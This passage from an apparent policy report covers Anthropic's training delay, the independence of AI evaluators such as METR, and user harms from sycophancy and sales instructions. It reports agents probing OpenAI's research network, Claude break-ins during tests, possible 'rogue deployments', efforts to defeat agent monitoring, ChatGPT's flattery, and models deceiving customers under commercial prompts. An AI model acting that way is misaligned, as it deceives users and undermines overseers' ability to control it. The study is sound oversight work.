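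The best evidence against that theory is that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already moved dozens of others indefinitely. A shortage of chips or a gap between training runs might explain an idle project, but neither would normally lead a company to reassign so many of the specialists it needs for the next one.

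Anthropic also had reasons to look careful. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with the company. On the day its shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Anthropic needs to recruit people who share those concerns. Businesses that give Claude access to their systems have reason to prefer a supplier known for security. If these pressures contributed to the delay, that would support Amodei's theory that competition can reward safety.

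Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after its shares began trading. The shares rose 15.9% that day to $106.45, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Each founder's stake gained about $3.5 billion on paper. But the delay may not have caused the rise, because Anthropic also published important results on cryptography that day, after a weekend of rumours about a breakthrough.

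The share offering could have influenced the timing in another way. Amodei announced the delay after Anthropic had already raised its money, so disappointed investors could no longer reduce the proceeds. That made it easier to be cautious, so the decision is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it were short of money or about to ask investors for more.

The timing also had a political reason. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI were growing. Amodei used the same essay to propose legislation, and he presented Anthropic's restrictions as first steps towards following it. A company that asks for limits on its whole industry is more persuasive if it has accepted some itself. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) is more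 cynical about Amodei's earlier essay, arguing that Anthropic uses existential risk as marketing and that slowing the frontier would protect its position. The leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had agreed with that earlier essay within hours, a much smaller commitment than delaying a training run.

### How six weeks can become two or three days

Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, losing six weeks would cut its lead almost in half. He also says the US lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months.

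Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). They think their model slightly underestimates the effect.

Both claims can be true because Amodei is measuring a delay to one training run in a commercial race, while Lifland is estimating when AI will become dangerous. That date depends on all the research that leads to later models, and most of that research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff can still test new methods on small models, prepare better data and improve existing models. They can apply what they learn when pretraining starts in January, so the resulting model should be better than one started in November. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that this smaller-scale work will let Anthropic "make up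 some (but far from all) of the delay".

An estimated loss of two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks' normal progress. Amodei's "far from all" suggests he expects a larger loss. Part of the disagreement may be real, but part could come from measuring different things, because Anthropic could lose several weeks on its next product and still reach a later, more dangerous level of capability almost on schedule.

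The 14-day wait could matter more than the longer, six-week delay. If a new model speeds up research on its successor, keeping it out of that research for two weeks delays the successor too, and the effect repeats with each generation. Lifland estimates that keeping the rule until AI becomes much more powerful would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

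Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait inadequate even under favourable assumptions. If a loss of control were six generations of Claude away, and no progress occurred during any of the waits, the waits would delay it by 84 days in total. Häggström objects most to Anthropic's refusal to adopt the longer wait without its competitors, arguing that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so.

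Amodei's position is at least consistent with his view of the race. Anthropic would lose far more from the longer wait, and would take that loss again with every new model while its rivals carried on. But this also means that Anthropic has so far chosen delays it expects to survive commercially. Mowshowitz fairly describes the company's wider record, saying that it sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has less choice than it appears to because of outside pressure.

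### Restraint by choice and restraint by rule

A voluntary decision shows what a company was willing to give up under the conditions it faced. Anthropic delayed its training run when it had one of the strongest models on the market and had just raised a record sum. OpenAI shelved Astra when it could reuse the base model and its safety failures were already under scrutiny. Neither decision is a reliable guide to what the company would do if it were falling behind, needed money and had a dangerous model that no outsider knew about.

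A rule is a better guide to a company's next decision if it specifies what triggers it, how long it applies and who checks compliance. Among Anthropic's new measures, the 14-day wait comes closest to this standard because it has a fixed length and applies to each model that advances the frontier. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier and which research counts as improving capabilities, and it can end the experiment. Its limits on military use were clearer, and it kept them under heavy pressure. They were also easier to defend because the Pentagon had to ask for a change, whereas a company can relax a rule about its own research without asking anyone else.

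Voluntary restraint can still address risks that rules miss. OpenAI could hold back Astra for a combination of faults that a rule might not have anticipated, and Anthropic could restrict Mythos Preview although its policy did not mention hacking. If the companies had done only what their rules required, they might have released both. These decisions also give legislators evidence that a leading developer can delay a product and stay in business.

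Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions". Jackson thinks OpenAI was right about Astra but should not have made the decision itself, because trailing companies have strong incentives to ignore similar warnings. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the commercial penalty for waiting, if someone could detect violations.

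Anthropic must next decide in January whether its security and alignment have improved enough to begin pretraining. As Amodei has described it, the condition is that the company itself is satisfied. If training starts on schedule, outsiders will need to see the evidence behind that decision to know whether the safety work succeeded or Anthropic decided it couldn't wait any longer.

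## Can outside evaluators stay independent?

Outside evaluators could examine such evidence on the public's behalf. But a frontier developer usually chooses its own evaluator, decides what the evaluator may see, and can choose someone else next time. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, even if it takes no money from the company. The external auditor in the Accord would have the same conflict of interest.

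Other industries have lived with this conflict for decades, and economists have measured what it does to the results.

### Factories, garages and credit ratings

The Indian state of Gujarat requires factories that could pollute heavily to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory used to hire and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state regulator, that covered 473 factories. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent engineers to repeat some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

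Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%, so at least 52 of every 59 offenders got a clean report. Many of the false readings sat just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory breaking the rules. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' character. The factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

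In New York State, private garages test vehicle exhaust, and drivers choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analyses 28 million tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. The state restricted what garages could charge, so leniency was one of the few ways left to compete.

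In *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found a similar pattern among credit rating agencies, which had much more to lose. These agencies judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, and those companies usually pay them to do it. Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated the business until Fitch grew into a third large agency. Fitch's market share grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare ratings across industries. Where Fitch's share rose by one standard deviation, the two older agencies' ratings went up by between a tenth and half of a step on the rating scale. Their ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default.

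The last two studies did not assign competition at random, so they are weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat experiment. For example, Fitch might have grown fastest in industries that were changing in other ways. But all three studies point in the same direction, and the last two give reason to doubt that a larger market of evaluators will be stricter.

### What carries over to AI

AI evaluation has the same arrangement that caused the trouble in these industries. The customer picks the examiner, while many of the people harmed by a lenient examination have no part in the deal.

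A lenient AI evaluator is harder to catch than a lenient pollution auditor. An engineer can put a second probe in a factory chimney and compare the reading with the auditor's and with the legal limit. Nobody has a comparable instrument for measuring whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. Without falsifying anything, a lenient evaluator could leave out a difficult test or interpret an ambiguous result favorably, and a second evaluator might struggle to prove that this was wrong.

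AI companies also have less reason to pressure evaluators, because a critical report on a model has no automatic effect, whereas the regulator in Gujarat could close a factory. That will change if customers or laws begin to require a clean report. Good behaviour by evaluators so far is therefore only modest evidence of how they will behave when billions of dollars depend on their findings.

Several leading AI evaluators, unlike the big credit rating agencies, are nonprofits or government bodies, and many of their staff chose the work because they worry about AI. A reputation for missing dangers would ruin these evaluators. This gives some protection against commercial pressure, though the rating agencies also had reputations to defend and still overrated mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

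### What evaluators can see and publish

METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, used to reject the title of auditor. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it said it had not claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its access has grown since then. For a review of an Anthropic report on sabotage, METR (2025) received internal documents and written answers, and interviewed key employees. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of a later report and also assessed what Anthropic had removed from the public one.

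Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that testing a model without the software around it can miss what a complete agent can do.

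In February and March 2026, METR tried a more independent arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company shared its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and confidential information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but that they could not have made it very hard to stop.

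Some earlier agreements required METR to submit its reports for a company's approval. In this pilot, the companies approved only the use of their own confidential information. But any of them could have withdrawn before giving that approval, and METR would not have told the public, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left.

METR openly describes what it did to preserve good relations with companies. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. None of this resembles a false pollution reading, and METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The concessions were small, but an evaluator with guaranteed access would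 not have to consider them.

| Evaluator | What it can see | For how long | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, in the four-company pilot | Internal models and confidential information | Four weeks | METR's donors; companies provide free use of models | METR, but companies approve the use of their confidential information |
| METR, assessing the speed of Anthropic's research | Test scores, training records and interviews | 11 weeks | As above | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
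| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | Continuing | As above | METR, after redactions in agreed categories |
| Accenture's embedded team at Anthropic | Access comparable to an employee's | Continuing | Accenture and Anthropic | No settled standard |
| UK and US government institutes | Models, often before release, by agreement with the company | Varies | Taxpayers | The institutes, within their agreements |

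None of these evaluators can block a release. The government institutes depend on companies for early access, though not for money. That may affect what they publish. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, left one of the companies whose models it had tested for escapes unnamed. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes it as the first regulator with binding enforcement powers over frontier AI.

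### A finding that readers could not check

METR's most revealing work on Anthropic so far concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic described the speedup as significant but less than a doubling. The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

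METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also suggested that describing a 1.97-fold speedup in AI progress as "roughly two" would have been more informative than describing it as less than two. The difference matters because a doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of the RSP's definition of a "highly capable" model, a classification that can make outside review mandatory.

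METR would probably not have published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) if it had simply adopted Anthropic's view. But readers had to take much of the evidence on trust. The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

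Anthropic's reason could be a good one, since publishing ways to accelerate AI research might make the race more dangerous. But a company protecting a commercial advantage would give the same reason and make the same redactions. METR's right to say where a redaction had affected its conclusions was a useful compromise. It let METR tell readers which conclusions they could not check, but it did not help them judge whether those conclusions were right.

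The assessment was also slow. METR published its review on 5 November, 113 days after the date the Risk Report described, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. METR worked from records and interviews, and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

### Money, friends and free tokens

METR takes no money from AI companies. It says it is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. The UK's AI Security Institute is among its donors. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months, which makes METR less dependent on any one supporter.

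METR has also tightened its rules on donations. Its founder once explained in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR would accept donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as those gifts made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses donations from anyone who works at a frontier developer. But companies still give it free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of their models, and it uses them for general research as well as evaluations.

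*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges counts tokens as a form of payment because they are worth money. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also traces some of METR's past funding to a grant-maker whose main donors had invested in Anthropic, but accepts that METR appears to have mostly cut that tie.

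The funding history is the weakest part of this case, because donors several steps removed have little control over what METR writes. Free tokens are a more practical problem. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, but a company that disliked a report could withdraw the tokens METR uses for other research. Gyges's most persuasive point is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. With about 35 employees, METR would also struggle to keep track of a company that employs thousands.

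Staff may be harder to protect from influence than budgets. The founder's post describes AI companies' rapidly rising pay as a constraint on METR's recruitment. An evaluator who expects to apply for a job at one of those companies has a personal reason to avoid antagonizing it, and a ban on donations doesn't remove that reason.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators who would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He considers this the key step in making it possible to verify any promise to slow down.

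There is a strong case for evaluators working inside AI companies. METR published its pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day before a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about agents probing the company's research network. Pre-release tests reveal little about what agents are doing in a company's internal experiments. An evaluator who could see the alert might have questioned the decision to let the internal test continue.

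METR reports that two short placements at AI companies each uncovered new vulnerabilities. Early in 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. Later in the year, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI.

The first partner Anthropic announced was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes testing models and safeguards. According to the announcement, no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and there is no settled way of funding them.

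Accenture has the staff that METR lacks, but it has more to lose from a damaging report. It earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it set up a business group with Anthropic and planned to train about 30,000 employees on Claude. If its evaluators reported a serious fault in Claude, they could hurt their colleagues' sales. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and rules out evaluators who hold shares in the company they evaluate, but a business partner could hold no shares and still have a financial interest in the result.

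The same update, dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and space in Anthropic's offices. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories of sensitive information and decides what falls into them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

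More evaluators will help if several of them examine the same questions and publish separately. They could do harm if they compete for the same work and Anthropic chooses among them, because that would recreate the market for exhaust tests.

An outside evaluator can also contribute to the problems it is supposed to detect. A letter from Rep. Casar's office notes that three of Claude's break-ins began in test environments connected with Irregular, a third-party evaluator. A company that helps run a test should not be the only outsider to investigate what went wrong in it.

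### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Both can watch decisions being made instead of reading about them later. But a government appoints and pays bank supervisors, who can demand documents and require changes, and the bank cannot dismiss them. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR and can end the arrangement.

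Embedded evaluators like METR have the advantage of being able to tell the public what they think, while bank supervisors must keep most of their findings confidential. METR's influence therefore depends on publication, which makes control over redactions more important than it would be at a bank.

Legal power did not stop some bank supervisors from adopting the banks' outlook. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to study its failures. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which supervisors deferred too much to the banks. One employee told him they saw this "capture" set in within three weeks of starting the job.

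Evaluators can lose their independence without any dishonesty. Those who work beside a company's engineers rely on them to explain complicated systems, and gradually learn which alarms everyone ignores. They also see how hard the engineers are trying. The risk may be greater in AI, where evaluators and developers often belong to the same small research community and much of the evidence is open to interpretation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* recommends that government and industry technical teams work closely together. That is good advice for finding faults, but it makes it harder for evaluators to keep their distance.

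Rotating evaluators is a common way to protect their independence. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step down after five years. Five years would be far too long in AI, but an evaluator who left after two months would barely have learned how the company's systems worked. One solution is to keep some evaluators inside the company for a year or so and have a second team, which never visits the office, judge the evidence they send back. The second team would know less about the company but would have no friendships with its staff that could bias its judgment.

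### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

The RSP sets rules for the people who review Anthropic's Risk Reports. It predates the embedded teams, so those rules do not clearly apply to them.

The policy prohibits a reviewing organisation, its individual reviewers and anyone above them in the chain of command from having a financial interest in Anthropic. It also prohibits these people from having a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, defined as a family tie, a romantic relationship or a shared home. The definition doesn't include friendship or a shared office building, so most of the social ties that worry Gyges would be allowed.

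The policy also directs Anthropic to choose reviewers who have good reasons to be candid. For example, it rules out teams whose revenue, reputation and success "depend entirely" on continuing to work with Anthropic and similar companies. The word "entirely" makes this a weak test, because an evaluator could depend on AI companies for 90% of its work and still pass.

Anthropic selects the reviewers in consultation with its board and with the approval of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees hold no shares, so their approval is a real safeguard against an obviously friendly reviewer. But they can only approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

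Reviewers receive the Risk Report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic then asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and whether the public redactions are reasonable. They may publish any concerns, including about how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

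The weakness of these reviews is that they come too late to inform management's decision about what to do with the models. Management has normally made that decision by the time the board and the Trust receive a report, and the reviewers' comments can arrive up to 37 days later. The comments may still change the next decision or embarrass the company over the last one. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

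About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The check does not assess whether the company's decisions were safe.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main difficulty in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The company can no longer pick a lenient evaluator | Few organisations are qualified |
| Payment from a common pool | The evaluator does not depend on the company for money | The company still controls access |
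| Re-checks by a second party | A lenient evaluator risks exposure | Many findings are judgements, not measurements |
| Public accreditation | Evaluators must meet a minimum standard | The standards hardly exist yet |

Random assignment works best when there are many evaluators. Only a few AI evaluators have the necessary skills and security, but choosing at random from even three would stop a company from always picking the one it liked best. Anthropic could begin without waiting for its rivals. The Trust could approve a short list of reviewers and pick one at random for each Risk Report.

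A common pool need not be expensive for the companies. Anthropic's share of its planned investment with Accenture is at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If every frontier developer paid the same percentage into a fund that none of them controlled, evaluators could buy their own tokens and offer better salaries. The fund's managers would still need protection from the companies, or they would take on the evaluators' conflict of interest.

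A second evaluator can deter leniency by re-checking only some of the first evaluator's reports. Suppose an evaluator gains $1 million by being lenient, because it keeps a contract, but would lose $10 million if exposed. It then has no financial reason to be lenient if the chance of exposure is above 10%. The second evaluator would need to re-check slightly more than one report in ten if it always recognises leniency, or more than one in five if it recognises leniency half the time. The true detection rate might be much lower because AI findings are so open to interpretation, in which case more reports would need re-checking.

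Publishing more evidence would let many people assess the risks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders should be able to form their own views instead of trusting an evaluator's judgement. Public evidence also makes it easier to tell which evaluators are competent and harder for a company to hire an overly friendly one. The redactions in METR's November assessment show the limit of this approach. Where a company cannot publish the evidence, a second evaluator should get the same access to it as the first.

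Evidence from the three older industries gives accreditation the least support. New York licensed its garages, Gujarat recognised its auditors, and US regulators gave the big credit rating agencies official status. This approval did not prevent the leniency the researchers found. Accreditation can keep out incompetent evaluators, but it does not change who chooses or pays the rest.

AI also lacks a good standard to accredit evaluators against. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* notes that the company holds an accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage their AI work. The certificate does not show that any particular model is safe. Cotra thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify cleanly, and wants evaluators to produce better evidence before the industry settles on standards. If governments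 accredited evaluators too soon, they could give official backing to tests that miss the most serious dangers.

Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators. Amodei also wants legislation to include such evaluators. Guaranteed access would be the most valuable part of any such plan, because independent funding does little for an evaluator that the company can still turn away.

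## Who protects users when their attention earns money?

The evaluations described so far mostly look for catastrophic dangers, such as help with weapons or a model escaping human control. But a chatbot can also harm the people who talk to it every day, and protecting them conflicts more directly with revenue, because a user who enjoys flattery may come back for more even if it is bad for them.

### How ChatGPT learned to flatter

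In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. To train an update, OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with reward signals for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check.

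A small change in the weight of one training signal can change which answer scores higher. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher total if user ratings make up less than a third of the weight. Above a third, training favours the flattering answer, even though nobody at the company asked for flattery.

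Sycophancy is AI researchers' term for this tendency to please users at the expense of other goals. The updated model praised people's ideas, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, with good results, and tried it on a small number of users, who liked it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that, according to four employees, these users were also more likely to come back every day. OpenAI had started tracking how often people used ChatGPT in early 2023, although some staff objected, and by 2025 the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. The company says it looks at this rate because it shows that ChatGPT is useful.

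The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the update felt wrong. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. OpenAI gives a milder account, saying that expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. In both accounts, the company had a warning from its own staff and launched the update anyway because users liked the model.

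This was a common-cause failure on a small scale. User approval had helped create the problem in training, and OpenAI then relied on user approval to decide whether the result was good. The automated tests could not catch the problem because none of those required for launch measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

### Withdrawing the update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

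The restored version, from late March, was also too flattering. Altman acknowledged this when he wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company kept GPT-4o as the default model until August.

OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, give its expert testers' impressions more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try an update first. It also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials looked good. That promise directly addresses the April decision, but OpenAI still judges for itself whether a problem is serious enough.

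Complaints worked quickly against the April update because its flattery was absurd. They are a poor defence against subtler flattery, since the people most at risk may be the ones who enjoy it most. In March, Altman and other leaders had received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and who would have looked like satisfied customers in the company's user statistics.

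### Protections for people in distress

OpenAI was slow to look for this kind of harm. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress. Yet staff had debated the danger as early as 2020, when people were falling in love with chatbots that another company, Replika, had built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger, who then worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

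Reporters at The New York Times identified almost 50 people who had gone through a mental health crisis while talking with ChatGPT. Of these people, nine needed hospital treatment and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. ChatGPT had periodically suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. His conversations with it about suicide began in March, so the 25 April update cannot explain how they started. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

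Case reports cannot show how common such harm is or how often ChatGPT causes it. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, but people who were already lonely may also have used it more.

OpenAI has since introduced several protections, mostly for teenagers and people in crisis:

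| Protection | What it is meant to do | Evidence on whether it works |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, the default model from August 2025 | Flatter less and challenge delusions | Outside researchers found it safer than GPT-4o, with weaknesses in long conversations |
| Searches for talk of suicide and self-harm | Find users in danger | No published measure of the effect on users in the sources cited here |
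| Parental controls, from September 2025 | Let parents set limits and receive some alerts | Florida alleges that they depend on families choosing to link their accounts |
| Age verification, planned for December 2025 | Give teenagers a more restricted model | Florida alleged in June 2026 that ChatGPT still did not verify ages |
| ChatGPT for Teens, from August 2026 | Add protections around suicide and sexual conversations | Common Sense Media, a child advocacy group, found that some do not work as intended |

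The best evidence of improvement concerns GPT-5. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many messages. The MIT laboratory also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, though GPT-5 still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. These tests measured the model's answers, so they do not show how many real users experienced less harm.

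Even rare problems affect many people at ChatGPT's scale. In a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users and heightened emotional attachment in 0.15%. Among 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures do not show that ChatGPT caused these problems, but mental health professionals told reporters that OpenAI may be understating the risk.

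The safer model also had a commercial drawback, because some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT be friendlier again and have erotic conversations with adults. OpenAI had just formed a council of outside experts on mental health and people's use of computers, but it announced the change first and planned to ask them later how erotica might affect users.

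The same month, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The message, which four employees described to the reporters, linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. This shows that managers saw the safer model's lower appeal as a competitive problem, but not that OpenAI weakened a particular protection to meet the goal.

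### An experiment with sales instructions

At OpenAI, commercial pressure affected the model through its training. A business that builds a product on someone else's model can apply pressure more directly by writing sales goals into the model's instructions. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how eight models responded to such instructions.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and retail. In each one, the model worked for a seller whose most profitable products were also the most likely to harm the customer. For example, a diabetic customer might ask about a supplement that was high in sugar. Each scenario had five versions, for a total of 160. They ranged from one with no commercial goal to one in which the model was told that "revenue is the only metric" and that it should leave out warnings that might make a customer hesitate.

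One AI model played the customer, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each conversation from 1 (the tested model protected the customer) to 10 (it fully followed the harmful instructions). Petrova and Burden counted a score of 7 or more as a catastrophic failure, meaning that the tested model had actively harmed or deceived the customer.

| Model | Catastrophic failures, all fields | Catastrophic failures, healthcare |
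|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17% | 31% |
| Mistral Large | 26% | 40% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 27% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 29% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32% | 24% |
| Grok 4.1 | 41% | 54% |

Six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios. Grok 4.1 told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions, and discouraged them from seeing a doctor. Models were no more careful when the possible harm was critical than when it was minor, which is the missing "red line" in the paper's title. Five of them did significantly worse as the stakes rose.

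Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with no catastrophic failures, but it also scored the conversations. To check for favouritism, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 conversations from related scenarios. Both scored Claude models higher than the others, by about the same margin as Claude did. Human reviewers also largely agreed with Claude's scores on 100 conversations. Bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

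The percentages are less reliable as a measure of danger in real shops because the simulated customers were trying to provoke bad behaviour, all the conversations were in English, and few businesses would put the most extreme instruction in writing. The paper is also unclear on whether the rates cover all five versions or only the most extreme. Some failures had little to do with commercial pressure. Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a trip to Syria and deceive their parents about it, even though it had been instructed to put customer safety first.

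A test built on written instructions would also miss what happened to GPT-4o, which learned in training to flatter people and keep them talking without anyone instructing it to. A model could refuse every harmful sales instruction and still be sycophantic, so a good score does not show that the developer's own commercial interests have left the model unaffected.

### What the states allege

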